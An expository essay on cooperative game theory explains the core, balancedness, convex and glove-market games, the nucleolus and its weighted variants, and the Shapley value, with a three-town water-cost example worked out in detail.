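# Choosing one division from the core of a cooperative game

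## What the core settles and what it leaves open

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve by binding agreement. The players are usually people, firms or towns that earn more together than apart, and the central problem is how they will, or should, divide the proceeds. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by working on its own. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881. Serrano credits Donald Gillies with rediscovering it and bringing it into game theory in 1959.

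Some games have no core divisions, while others have infinitely many, and a player's share can differ enormously between them. The same town may collect everything in one core division and nothing in another. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, give this as the motive for studying other solutions. Several of those solutions pick out one division, but on quite different grounds, such as keeping complaints small or paying players for what they contribute.

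### Games, divisions and the core

A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players, N, and a number v(S) for every coalition S, meaning every nonempty subset of N. The coalition's worth, v(S), is the total that its members can secure by themselves. The grand coalition is N itself. Three players can form seven coalitions, so a three-player game is a list of seven numbers. With n players the list has 2ⁿ − 1 entries.

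The theory usually assumes transferable utility, which means that the players have a common currency (in practice, money) and can pass it to one another without loss. They can then split v(N) any way they like. A division, or payoff vector, x is a list of payments, one per player, that adds up to v(N). The members of S receive a total of x(S).

*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) gives an example of a reasonable-looking division that one participant would reject. Three municipalities could build separate water supplies for $6.5 million, $4.2 million and $1.5 million, or a joint one for $10.6 million, which would save them $1.6 million in total. If they split the joint cost by population, the largest municipality would owe about $7.07 million, so it would do better to build alone for $6.5 million. Similarly, the two larger municipalities could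 build a plant together for $10.3 million, so they would do better to leave if their combined share exceeded that amount.

A division x of v(N) belongs to the core if every coalition S gets at least what it could earn on its own, so that x(S) ≥ v(S). *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) treats this as the strictest of three levels of stability. At the weakest level, the players divide the whole of v(N). At the middle level, each player also gets at least what they could earn alone. The core extends this guarantee to every group.

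Each lower bound in this definition implies an upper bound on what the other players receive. The payments add up to v(N), so if S receives at least v(S), the players outside S together receive at most v(N) − v(S), which is the amount they add to the total by joining S. This makes the core easy to find for three players, since no player can receive more than they add by joining the other two.

A selection rule assigns exactly one division to every game. It satisfies core selection if it picks a core division whenever the core is nonempty. Some well-known rules do not satisfy this property.

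### When the core is nonempty

Whether the core contains any division depends on how much the smaller coalitions can earn compared with the grand coalition. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) gives an example in which a single player earns nothing, any two players earn 10, and all three earn 12. A division in the core must give each pair at least 10. Adding the three pairs' shares counts every player twice, so the total must be at least 15, but the players have only 12. However they divide it, some pair receives 8 or less and could earn 10 on its own. If a pair leaves, the three players together earn 10 instead of 12, a loss of nearly 17%.

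The mathematicians Olga Bondareva, in 1963, and Lloyd Shapley, in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967), turned this kind of counting into an exact condition. It is easiest to understand as a statement about timetables. Suppose each player has one unit of time to spread over the coalitions they belong to. A coalition S that works for a fraction λ(S) of the time, with all its members present, earns λ(S)·v(S). The core is nonempty if and only if no such timetable earns more than v(N), which is what the players earn by spending all their time together. As a formula:

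Σ λ(S)·v(S) ≤ v(N)

for all weights λ(S) ≥ 0 such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Game theorists call a game that meets this condition balanced. In the game with pairs worth 10, each pair can work half the time, which earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, more than 12, so the core is empty.

*Cooperative Games* (Manea, 2017) gives one half of the proof in a line. If x is in the core, then x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so any timetable earns at most Σ λ(S)·x(S). Each player's payment appears in that sum with weights that add up to 1, so the sum equals x(N), which is v(N). Therefore, if a game has a core, no timetable earns more than v(N).

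For the converse, consider the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition at once. Finding it is a linear program, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. By the duality theorem for linear programs, this payment equals the earnings of the best timetable. So if no timetable earns more than v(N), the players have enough money to satisfy every coalition. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) attributes the duality argument to Bondareva and a short proof with convex cones to Shapley. *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) derives the result using the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which links consistent prices to the absence of riskless profit.

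Most timetables don't need to be checked. *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics* (Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter, 2023) describes the coalitions in a timetable as a generalised partition of the players and lists the timetables that need checking for up to seven players. With three players, if coalitions never lose by merging, only the half-time arrangement needs checking, and the condition reduces to v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2v(N). Modica's *Class notes on Cooperative Games* works out the symmetric case where all three players together earn 1 and each pair earns the same amount. The core is empty if each pair can earn more than 2/3, and it contains only the equal split if each pair can earn exactly 2/3.

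The core can also be empty for larger groups, even when cooperation increases savings at every step. Young and colleagues describe seven users who save 63 together, while any five of them could save 48. However the 63 is divided, groups of five receive 45 on average, five sevenths of the total. At least one group of five therefore gets at least 3 less than it could save by itself.

Empty cores are less of a worry in ordinary markets. In *On Market Games*, Shapley and Shubik (1968) studied traders who exchange goods for money and have concave utility functions, which roughly means that extra units of a good never become more valuable as a trader acquires more. They proved that every such market generates a game in which the whole group and every subgroup of traders have a nonempty core. They also proved that any game with this property can arise from such a market.

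### The three-town game

Three towns, A, B and C, are considering a joint water project. Each could build its own plant for 200. A and B could build one together for 340, and A and C for 370. B and C lie too far apart to gain anything from a shared plant, so supplying the two of them costs 400 either way. A plant for all three costs 480. The worth of a coalition is what its members save compared with building separately:

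| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 120 |

The half-time test gives 60 + 30 + 0 = 90, far below twice 120, so the core is nonempty.

A ceiling and a floor on each town's share of the savings describe the core completely. A and C can save 30 without B, so B adds 90 to their savings and can receive at most 90. A and B can save 60 without C, which limits C to 60. B and C save nothing without A, so A's ceiling is 120. No town can receive less than zero, because each can build alone. A's share can therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 120. A might pay 80 for its water supply or it might pay 200, and in either case the other two towns could not gain by leaving.

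The divisions that give no town less than zero can be drawn as an equilateral triangle. At each corner one town takes all 120, and its payment falls steadily to zero at the opposite side. B's ceiling of 90 cuts the tip off B's corner, and C's ceiling of 60 cuts a bigger tip off C's corner. This leaves a pentagon with corners at (120, 0, 0), (60, 0, 60), (0, 60, 60), (0, 90, 30) and (30, 90, 0), with payments in the order A, B, C.

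The tip at B's corner is an equilateral triangle with sides a quarter as long as the original's (30 against 120), so it has one sixteenth of the area, or 6.25%. The tip at C's corner has sides half as long as the original's, so it has a quarter of the area, or 25%. The tips do not overlap, since no division of 120 can give both B more than 90 and C more than 60. The core therefore covers 100 − 6.25 − 25 = 68.75% of the triangle.

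So stability rules out less than a third of the possible divisions. B cannot hold out for 100 and C cannot hold out for 70, but the divisions that remain include some that look very odd. For example, (0, 60, 60) is in the core even though it gives nothing to A, who belongs to every coalition that saves anything. A cannot tempt B away from this division, because the two of them would save only the 60 that B already has. A cannot tempt C away either, because they would save only 30 together and C already has 60.

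With two players, the core narrows the choice even less. Modica points out that if two partners can each earn something alone and more together, the core contains every split of the extra amount.

### Why convex games have large cores

The three-town game belongs to a class of games whose cores are always large. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the increase in worth when that player joins it. A game is convex if a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows, or in symbols, if

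v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

whenever T contains S and player i belongs to neither. Town B adds nothing on its own, 60 when it joins A, nothing when it joins C, and 90 when it joins A and C together. The contributions of A and C grow in the same way, so the game is convex.

Suppose the towns join the project one at a time and each receives what it adds on arrival. If the order is A, C, B, then A gets 0, C gets 30 and B gets 90. In a convex game, this procedure produces a core division whatever the order. To see why, consider any coalition S. On arrival, each member of S joins a group that contains all the members of S who came earlier, and perhaps some other players. By convexity, it adds at least as much to that group as it would have added to the earlier members of S alone. The latter amounts sum to v(S), so the members of S receive at least v(S) between them.

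This explains why a convex game has a large core. The first player to arrive gets only what they could earn alone, which is the least any core division can give them. The last gets everything they add to the rest, which is the most any core division can give them. Since every player is first in some orders and last in others, each player's payment covers that whole range across the core. Informally, a convex game generates most of its surplus in the later steps of cooperation, and a small coalition that leaves cannot take that surplus with it.

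Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that these cores have an especially regular structure. Their corners are precisely the divisions that the joining orders produce, as Oyama (2023) proves in *Cores of Convex Games*, a set of lecture slides on Shapley's results. Three towns can arrive in six orders, but the pentagon has five corners because the two orders in which A arrives last give the same division, with A receiving 120.

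### The glove market and its one core division

A core can also be a single point. This happens in a market where one trader owns a left glove and two others each own a right glove, with a pair worth 1 and a single glove worth nothing. Apartsin and Holzman (2003), in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, note that teachers traditionally use this market to illustrate the basic ideas of the subject.

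In the glove game with one left glove and two right gloves, a core division can give no trader more than they add to the group's total. The left-glove owner can make the only possible pair with either right-glove owner, so the other right-glove owner adds nothing and can receive nothing. This is true of both right-glove owners, so the only core division is (1, 0, 0), with everything going to the left-glove owner. If one right-glove owner held out for even a small share, the other two traders could sell a pair without them and keep that share. The division is also the competitive market outcome, since right gloves are in oversupply and their market-clearing price must be zero.

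The game is not convex, because contributions fall as the coalition grows. A right-glove owner adds 1 to the left-glove owner alone but nothing once the other right glove is present. The core is also not large in Sharkey's sense. A core is large if the players can reduce any list of payments that satisfies every coalition, even one that totals more than they have, to a core division without raising anyone's payment. In the glove market, paying 0 to the left-glove owner and 1 to each right-glove owner satisfies every coalition, but that list cannot be reduced to (1, 0, 0) because the left-glove owner's payment would have to rise. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) records that every convex game has a large core, while some games with nonempty cores do not.

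People can still dispute whether the division is fair, even though the core settles which one is stable. Modica imagines telling the left-glove owner that their glove, too, is worth nothing without a right glove, so they should not complain about getting a little less than 1. The core is also very sensitive to small changes in the number of owners. With 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right ones, each with a different owner, the left-glove owners take everything. If two more left-glove owners arrive, the economic situation barely changes, but the left-glove owners now get nothing.

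Apartsin and Holzman report a related objection by the game theorist Michael Maschler. Suppose two traders own two left gloves each and three traders own one right glove each. With four left gloves and three right ones, the only core division gives 1 to each right-glove owner and nothing to the others. But if either left-glove trader does not take part, the rest can make only two pairs instead of three. Maschler observed that the market has too many left gloves but not too many people holding them, and that a left-glove trader is unlikely to settle for zero. This seems a serious objection both to reading the core as a forecast and to calling it fair.

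These examples apply to more than gloves. According to Apartsin and Holzman, Kalai and Zemel proved that every game with nonnegative worths in which every subgroup has a core is a glove market with enough kinds of glove. The three-town game is one such game.

### Stability and fairness

A division is stable if no group would do better by leaving, and fair if the players could defend it to one another by some principle. The two are easy to confuse. Serrano associates the core with prediction, and the Shapley value, an average of a player's marginal contributions, with the normative question of what players ought to receive.

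The glove market has a stable division that many people would hesitate to call fair. Conversely, a division that seems fair can be unstable. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) describes a three-player game in which two particular players must cooperate to produce anything and the third adds nothing. Every core division gives the third player zero. An equal split has obvious appeal as a fair outcome, but the two productive players could leave and keep everything. The paper also examines a compromise rule that puts three quarters of the weight on the Shapley value and one quarter on equal division. This rule gives the third player one twelfth of the total, which still puts the division outside the core.

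The separation is not perfect, because the core inequalities can also be read as fairness conditions. Young and colleagues set out a principle from public-utility economics that every group of users should pay at least the extra cost of serving it, since otherwise the remaining users subsidise it. They show that this is mathematically equivalent to requiring that no group pay more than its cost of going alone. The no-subsidy argument still applies when the law compels everyone to take part and nobody can threaten to leave. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* offers another fairness reading, in which it is only fair that all coalitions obtain their worth if one does.

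These readings strengthen the case for the core as a minimum standard of fairness, but they give little help in choosing a division within it. In the three-town game, both (120, 0, 0) and (0, 60, 60) are free of subsidies, although A receives 120 in the first and nothing in the second. Camacho and colleagues likewise treat core membership as necessary but not sufficient for players to accept a division.

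### Six divisions of the same savings

Choosing one division from the core requires a further principle. Several leading rules start from a coalition's complaint, v(S) − x(S), which is positive when the coalition could do better alone and negative when it is better off staying. Others start from contributions, equality or the shape of the core. In the three-town game, six of these rules give six different divisions, all in the core. A's payment ranges from 40 to 65, and C receives twice as much under the equal split as under the per capita nucleolus.

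| Rule | A | B | C | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 45 | 45 | 30 | Make the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest |
| Per capita nucleolus | 65 | 35 | 20 | Do the same with complaints per member |
| Shapley value | 55 | 40 | 25 | Pay each town its average marginal contribution over all joining orders |
| Equal split | 40 | 40 | 40 | Pay every town the same |
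| Tau value | 53.3 | 40 | 26.7 | Compromise between the most and the least each town can reasonably claim |
| Core-centre | 50 | 41.8 | 28.2 | Take the centre of gravity of the core |

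## Minimising the largest complaint: the nucleolus

The core requires only that no coalition has a positive complaint, regardless of how much each would lose by leaving. At the equal split of the three-town game, A and B would together lose 20 by leaving, while B and C would lose 80, but both pairs count as satisfied. Schmeidler (1969), in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, used the sizes of these losses to choose a single division, the nucleolus.

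*Nucleoli as maximizers of collective satisfaction functions* (Sudhölter and Peleg, 1998) quotes Michael Maschler's explanation of the idea, a story about an arbitrator who has to divide v(N) and measures each coalition's dissatisfaction by its complaint. The arbitrator first finds the divisions that make the largest complaint as small as possible. If there are several, the arbitrator tells the coalitions with the largest complaint that nothing more can be done for them, then chooses among those divisions to reduce the next-largest complaint, and so on.

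*The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) compares this with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, with coalitions in place of individuals. The coalition with the largest complaint is also the closest to leaving, so minimising its complaint gives the agreement the widest safety margin. At the nucleolus of the three-town game, every coalition would lose at least 30 by leaving, so the engineers could have underestimated any coalition's savings by up to 30 without giving it a reason to leave.

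### The ordered list of complaints

We compare two divisions by listing, for each, the complaints of all coalitions except N (whose complaint is always zero) from largest to smallest. The division with the smaller first entry is better. If the first entries are equal, we compare the second entries, then the third, and so on, as when putting words in alphabetical order. Let θ(x) be the ordered list of complaints at x. The nucleolus is the division x for which θ(x) comes before θ(y) in this lexicographic order for every other division y.

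Three divisions from the table of rules give the following complaints in the three-town game:

| Division (A, B, C) | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus (45, 45, 30) | −45 | −45 | −30 | −30 | −45 | −75 |
| Shapley value (55, 40, 25) | −55 | −40 | −25 | −35 | −50 | −65 |
| Equal split (40, 40, 40) | −40 | −40 | −40 | −20 | −50 | −80 |

All three divisions are in the core, so all their complaints are negative. The nucleolus has the lowest maximum complaint, at −30, compared with −25 for the Shapley value and −20 for the equal split.

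The definition also works when the core is empty. In an example by Iñarra and colleagues, three players earn 42 together, players 1 and 2 can earn 20, players 1 and 3 can earn 30, and players 2 and 3 can earn 40. The equal split gives each player 14, so players 2 and 3 receive 28 together and have a complaint of 12. Moving 10 from player 1 to player 2 reduces that complaint to 2, but it leaves players 1 and 3 with 18, raising their complaint to 12. Moving the 10 to player 3 instead gives payments of (4, 14, 24), and every pair has a complaint of exactly 2. This division is the nucleolus. Every pair would still gain by leaving, but no division could reduce the largest gain below 2.

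### One division, and in the core if there is one

A best list always exists because complaints change continuously with the payments and the search can be limited to a bounded set of divisions. To prove that only one division has the best list, one can average two candidate divisions, as in lecture notes on cooperative games hosted by Queen Mary University of London.

Suppose two different divisions, x and y, both had the best list. Their lists would be identical, although a given coalition could appear at different places in them. Some coalition must have different complaints at x and y, since otherwise every player would receive the same in both. Let t be the highest value for which the set of coalitions with a complaint of exactly t differs between x and y. Because the lists are identical, the two sets have the same number of coalitions, m.

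The average division is z = (x + y)/2, and each coalition's complaint at z is the average of its complaints at x and y. Coalitions with complaints above t have the same complaints at z. A coalition has a complaint of t at z only if it has that complaint at both x and y, and fewer than m coalitions do. All other complaints at z are below t. The list for z is therefore better than the list shared by x and y, which contradicts the assumption that their list was the best.

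The nucleolus satisfies core selection. If the core is nonempty, some division has no positive complaints. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, so its largest complaint cannot be positive either, and it therefore lies in the core.

The rule has two versions. The nucleolus proper is limited to divisions that give every player at least what they could earn alone, while the prenucleolus allows any division of v(N). They can differ in games where cooperation is harmful. In an example from the Queen Mary lecture notes, players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 1, 2 and 1 alone, players 2 and 3 can earn 5 together, and all three earn only 4. The prenucleolus is (0, 1.5, 2.5), which gives player 1 less than they could earn alone. The nucleolus is (1, 2, 1), the only division that gives every player at least what they could earn alone.

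The nucleolus and prenucleolus coincide whenever the core is nonempty, because every core division gives each player at least their individual worth. They also coincide if coalitions never lose by merging. To see why, suppose the prenucleolus gave some player less than they could earn alone. Adding that player to a coalition would then increase its complaint, so every coalition with the largest complaint would already contain the player. A small transfer to the player from everyone else would reduce all of these complaints, contradicting the fact that the prenucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible.

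### Computing the nucleolus with linear programs

The arbitrator's procedure translates into a sequence of linear programs. The first one finds the smallest possible value, ε, of the largest complaint:

minimise ε, subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N, and x(N) = v(N).

In the three-town game, let a, b and c be the towns' payments. The constraints for C and for AB are c ≥ −ε and a + b ≥ 60 − ε. Adding them gives 120 ≥ 60 − 2ε, so ε cannot be lower than −30. The division (60, 30, 30) achieves this minimum. When ε = −30, both constraints must hold with equality, which fixes C's payment at 30 and leaves 90 for A and B.

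The least core is the set of divisions that solve this first program. In the three-town game it is the line segment from (60, 30, 30) to (30, 60, 30). In the triangle diagram, lowering ε moves every side of the pentagon inward at the same rate. At ε = −30, the side that started where C receives nothing meets the side that started where C receives 60, and only the segment remains. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1977) took this geometric approach in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*. They report that the nucleolus lies in the least core if the game is zero-monotonic, which means that a player who joins a coalition always adds at least what they could earn alone.

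Young and colleagues interpret ε as a tax. If the core is empty, ε is the smallest uniform tax on breakaway coalitions that would make some division stable. In the game where any two players earn 10 and all three earn 12, the tax is 2, because each pair receives 8 at the equal split, 2 less than it could earn on its own. If ε is negative, the tax becomes a subsidy. The three towns could promise a bonus of 30 to any coalition that left and still find a division under which no coalition would gain by leaving.

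The second program keeps the complaints of C and AB at −30 and minimises the largest of the others. With c = 30, the constraint for AC is a + 30 ≥ 30 − ε, which is the same as A's constraint, a ≥ −ε. B's constraint is b ≥ −ε, and the constraint for BC is easier to satisfy. Since a + b = 90, adding the constraints for A and B gives 90 ≥ −2ε, so ε cannot be lower than −45. At that minimum, A and B must receive 45 each, and the procedure ends at (45, 45, 30).

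After each program, the procedure fixes only those complaints that have the same value in every optimal solution. At (60, 30, 30), B's complaint is also −30, but it is lower at other points of the least core. Fixing B's payment at 30 because of this one solution would end the procedure at (60, 30, 30) and miss the nucleolus. There is always at least one complaint to fix. If every remaining coalition had a complaint below ε in some optimal solution, the average of those solutions would put all these complaints below ε, so ε would not have been the minimum. According to the Queen Mary lecture notes, n programs are enough for n players if the procedure also removes constraints that the earlier ones already determine.

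In convex games such as this one, a formula can replace the first program. Iñarra and colleagues report a result by Arin and Iñarra that the coalitions with the largest complaint at the nucleolus of a convex game always include either a partition of the players or the complements of the coalitions in a partition. For a partition into k coalitions, the common complaint is the sum of their worths minus v(N), divided by k. The partition into C and AB gives (60 − 120)/2 = −30. The partition into B and AC gives −45, A and BC give −60, and the three single towns give −40. The corresponding formula for complements gives −50 for the three pairs. The highest of these values is −30, so the first program fixes the complaints of C and AB at −30.

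### Checking the answer with Kohlberg's test

Elon Kohlberg found a way in 1971 to check a proposed division without solving any of these programs. Nguyen (2016), in *Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus*, sets out the steps. First, collect the coalitions with the largest complaint and check whether the collection is balanced. A collection is balanced if the players can fill a timetable, of the kind used to test for a nonempty core, with its coalitions alone and give each of them some time. Then add the coalitions with the next-largest complaint and check again, and continue until all coalitions are in. The division is the prenucleolus if and only if the collection is balanced at every step. (The test for the nucleolus proper makes an extra allowance for players who receive exactly what they could earn alone, and there are none here.)

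At (45, 45, 30), the test goes as follows:

- C and AB have the largest complaint, −30. Each works full time, so the collection is balanced.
- A, B and AC come next, at −45. The time shares can be 3/4 for C, 1/2 for AB, 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/4 for AC. Each town's shares add up to 1.
- BC comes last, at −75. Now all six coalitions are in, and each can work a third of the time.

The division (50, 40, 30) is also in the least core. C and AB again have the largest complaint, and they pass the test. B is the only coalition at the next level, −40. In the collection of these three coalitions, A belongs only to AB, so AB must work full time, which leaves B no time to work by itself. The test fails because a transfer from A to B can still reduce B's complaint without changing the complaints of C and AB.

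The general reason is similar. Suppose the players change their payments by amounts y that add up to zero, without increasing any complaint in a balanced collection. Every coalition S in the collection then has y(S) ≥ 0. If we multiply each y(S) by the coalition's time share and add the results, each player's change counts once, so the total is zero. Each y(S) must therefore be zero, and no complaint in the collection has fallen. Kohlberg also proved the converse, that if a collection is not balanced, some transfer reduces one of its complaints without increasing the others.

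### Absolute priority for the largest complaint

Maschler was not fully convinced by his own argument about the arbitrator. He asked whether keeping a few of the largest complaints as low as possible is really more stable than letting them rise slightly so that many others can fall substantially. He thought the lexicographic order was the part of the definition that was hard to motivate.

The three-town game contains a mild version of this conflict. The six complaints add up to −270 under every division, so reducing some means increasing others. Moving from the nucleolus to the Shapley value increases the complaints of B, C and BC by 20 in total and reduces those of A, AB and AC by the same total. The nucleolus resolves this conflict using only the largest complaint, which this move would raise from −30 to −25.

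Sudhölter and Peleg respond with the Lorenz comparison, a standard test from the study of inequality. For each division, they calculate every coalition's margin, the amount it would lose by leaving. They then total the smallest margin alone, the two smallest, the three smallest, and so on. One division dominates another if none of its totals is lower and at least one is higher.

| Division | Smallest | Two | Three | Four | Five | All six |
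|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 30 | 60 | 105 | 150 | 195 | 270 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 60 | 100 | 150 | 205 | 270 |
| Equal split | 20 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 190 | 270 |

The nucleolus dominates the equal split, so even someone who rejects absolute priority for the largest complaint has a reason to prefer it. It does not dominate the Shapley value, which has a larger sum of the five smallest margins. Sudhölter and Peleg prove that no division dominates the prenucleolus, but other divisions can share this property. They also discuss Kohlberg's result that the prenucleolus is the only division that minimises a certain weighted version of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. The weights still have to be chosen, so it seems to me that the result restates the priority for the largest complaint rather than justifying it.

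The case for giving the largest complaint absolute priority is probably strongest when a single defection would wreck the project. Otherwise, the case has to rest on fairness between coalitions or on different grounds, such as the consistency axioms from which Sobolev derived the prenucleolus in 1975.

### Why A and B receive the same amount

The nucleolus gives A and B 45 each, even though A can save 30 with C and B can save nothing with C.

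A defender of the nucleolus can reply that A's option of leaving with C is worthless at these payments. C already receives 30, which is all that A and C can save together. To persuade C to leave, A would have to give it the full 30 and would get nothing, as it would alone. Maschler and colleagues describe a general pattern in zero-monotonic games, where every pair of players at the nucleolus splits equally the difference between the outcomes they could impose on each other with the help of their best allies. C cannot help A against B, so A and B split their 90 equally.

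A and C can save 30 together, which is the most they could save without changing the nucleolus. It would remain (45, 45, 30) if they could save any amount from 0 to 30, but if they could save 40, it would be (50, 40, 30). Sudhölter and Peleg show that the prenucleolus never gives a player less than another who is no more useful to any coalition. This rules out giving A less than B, but it does not guarantee A more than B.

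Young and colleagues' example of three municipalities is starker. The total saving is $1.6 million. The second municipality can save $0.4 million with either of the others, which can save nothing without it. The nucleolus still gives each municipality a third of the total, about $0.53 million. The same reply applies, because a pair can save only $0.4 million and either of the others would want more than that to break away with the second municipality.

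This reply is only partly convincing, because the nucleolus itself determines how much C receives. If C received 20 instead of 30, A could offer C 20 and keep 10, so A's option would have some value. Whether C should receive 30 depends on how one measures complaints.

### Complaints per member

In *Axiomatizations of symmetrically weighted solutions*, Kleppe, Reijnierse and Sudhölter (2013) point out that the classical nucleolus treats all complaints as equally important, whatever the size of the coalition. For example, a complaint of 100 from a coalition of two players counts the same as a complaint of 100 from a coalition of fifty.

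Suppose fifty towns can save 50,000 by themselves, a fifty-first town raises the savings to 50,510, and no other coalition can save anything. The nucleolus splits the extra 510 equally between the newcomer and the group of fifty, so the newcomer receives 255 and each of the others gains 5.10.

The per capita nucleolus divides each coalition's complaint by the number of members in the coalition and then applies the same procedure. In the example with fifty-one towns, every town gains 10. Kleppe and colleagues trace this version to work by Grotte in 1970.

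The per capita nucleolus replaces ε with |S|ε in each constraint, where |S| is the number of members of S. In the three-town game, the constraints for C and AB become c ≥ −ε and a + b ≥ 60 − 2ε. Adding them gives 120 ≥ 60 − 3ε, so the minimum is ε = −20 and C receives 20. Cooperation between C and the pair AB creates a surplus of 60, which the per capita version splits among the three towns instead of between the two coalitions, as the classical nucleolus does.

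A and B now have 100 to divide. In the second program, the constraints that bind are those for AC and BC:

a + 20 ≥ 30 − 2ε and b + 20 ≥ −2ε.

Adding them gives 140 ≥ 30 − 4ε, so the smallest possible ε is −27.5. The resulting division is (65, 35, 20). Compared with the classical nucleolus, A gains 20, while B and C each lose 10. A now receives 30 more than B, which is the difference between what A and B could each save with C. *Monotonicity and Weighted Prenucleoli* (Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter, 2020) explains that Kohlberg's test also works here, provided the complaints are ordered by their per capita sizes.

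Calleja and colleagues also give a reason for measuring complaints per member. Suppose v(N) rises and the players share the increase equally, so that each receives α more. A coalition of k members then receives kα more, so its complaint per member falls by α. This is true for every k, so adding α to each payment in the old best division gives the new best one. They prove that no other fixed weighting of complaints has this property. If the three towns' savings rise from 120 to 150, the per capita nucleolus gives each town 10 more, while the classical nucleolus gives C 15 more and A and B 7.50 more each. Arin (2010) notes in *Monotonic core solutions* that in some other games the classical nucleolus reduces a player's payment when v(N) rises.

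The per capita version has two problems when the core is empty. Young and colleagues credit the economist Reinhard Selten with noticing that it can pay players who contribute nothing to any coalition, and they add that it can leave players with less than they could earn alone. For example, suppose any two of three players earn 10, all three earn 12, and a fourth player contributes nothing. Without a separate guarantee of individual worths, the per capita rule gives the first three players 4.25 each and charges the fourth 0.75, which slightly reduces the pairs' complaints. The classical prenucleolus gives the fourth player zero. These problems disappear when the core is nonempty, since a core division must give a player who contributes nothing exactly zero.

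### Is the unit arbitrary?

Complaints can be weighted in infinitely many other ways, and the choice between them can look arbitrary. Kleppe and colleagues note that any positive weights lead to a core division when there is one, because multiplying a complaint by a positive number never changes its sign. They also show that a weighted nucleolus gives the same payment to players who contribute the same to every coalition if and only if, for a given set of players, the weights depend only on coalition size. Requiring equal treatment therefore rules out different weights for coalitions of the same size, but it does not determine how the weights should vary with size.

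Young and colleagues consider a different unit, which divides a coalition's complaint by its worth. They question whether participants with very different stakes in a project should share unexpected costs equally, as they would under the per capita rule. Their proportional nucleolus divides such costs in proportion to the benefits each participant receives. But it can also produce extreme divisions:

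| Unit of complaint | Three towns (A, B, C) | Three municipalities ($ million saved) |
|---|---|---|
| Per coalition | 45, 45, 30 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 |
| Per member | 65, 35, 20 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 |
| In proportion to worth | 120, 0, 0 | 0, 1.6, 0 |

In both examples, the proportional rule gives everything to the one player without whom nobody can save anything. Its division of the savings also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the game. Suppose C has a private income of 100, unrelated to water, and the analyst adds it to the worth of every coalition that contains C. The proportional nucleolus then gives C 137.5, so C's share of the savings rises from 0 to 37.5. Under the classical and per capita rules, C's payoff would rise by exactly 100, and its share of the savings would not change. The proportional rule therefore makes sense only if the worths measure savings over going alone,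 which is how Young and colleagues use it.

Their tax interpretation suggests a partial answer to the objection that the choice of unit is arbitrary. The three units correspond to a fixed tax on each coalition that leaves, a fixed tax on each of its members, and a tax proportional to the coalition's worth. If a breakaway group mainly has to pay for one set of lawyers and engineers, its cost of leaving is roughly fixed, which favours the classical unit. If each member has to pay for a new connection, the per capita unit fits better. The choice is therefore partly a factual question, at least for someone who values the nucleolus for its stability. Someone who values it for its fairness still has to decide whether coalitions or people should count equally.

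The choice of unit matters more in some cases than in others. Young and colleagues applied all three units to a water project in southern Sweden, where 18 municipalities, in six groups, had to share a cost of 83.82 million kronor. For five of the groups, the choice of unit changed the bill by no more than about half a million. The sixth group, Kävlinge and Lomma, would have paid 10.91 million to build alone. Its bill was 5.00 million under the classical nucleolus, 3.94 million under the per capita version and 3.52 million under the proportional one.

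## Paying for contribution: the Shapley value

The nucleolus gives A and B the same amount in the three-town game, although A is the more useful partner. Someone who thinks players should receive what they contribute will want a rule that gives A more than B.

Paying for contribution is an old principle in economics, but Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, points out that if it is applied directly, the payments do not generally add up to v(N). In the three-town game, A adds 120 when it joins the other two towns, B adds 90 and C adds 60. These contributions total 270, but the towns have only 120 to share.

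The problem comes from treating every town as the last to join. We can avoid this by having the towns join one at a time and paying each what it adds on arrival, the procedure that produced the corners of the core. But a town's pay then depends on when it joins, and B can receive 90 or nothing. The Shapley value removes this arbitrariness by averaging each town's pay over all possible orders of joining.

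In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) wanted the rule partly as a way for players to evaluate the prospect of playing a game. Game theory assumes that players can evaluate every prospect they might face, and having to play a game is one of them. Hart describes the value as an advance estimate of what a player can expect from a game, like the price someone might put on a lottery ticket. Such an estimate doesn't have to be a division that every coalition would accept.

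### Six orders of joining

Each row of this table shows what the three towns add when they join in the given order:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 330 | 240 | 150 |
| Average | 55 | 40 | 25 |

The Shapley value is therefore (55, 40, 25). A gains the most when it arrives last, because the other two towns could save nothing without it.

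A player's contribution depends only on who has already joined, and not on the order in which they came. This allows a shorter formula. For player i in a game with n players, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

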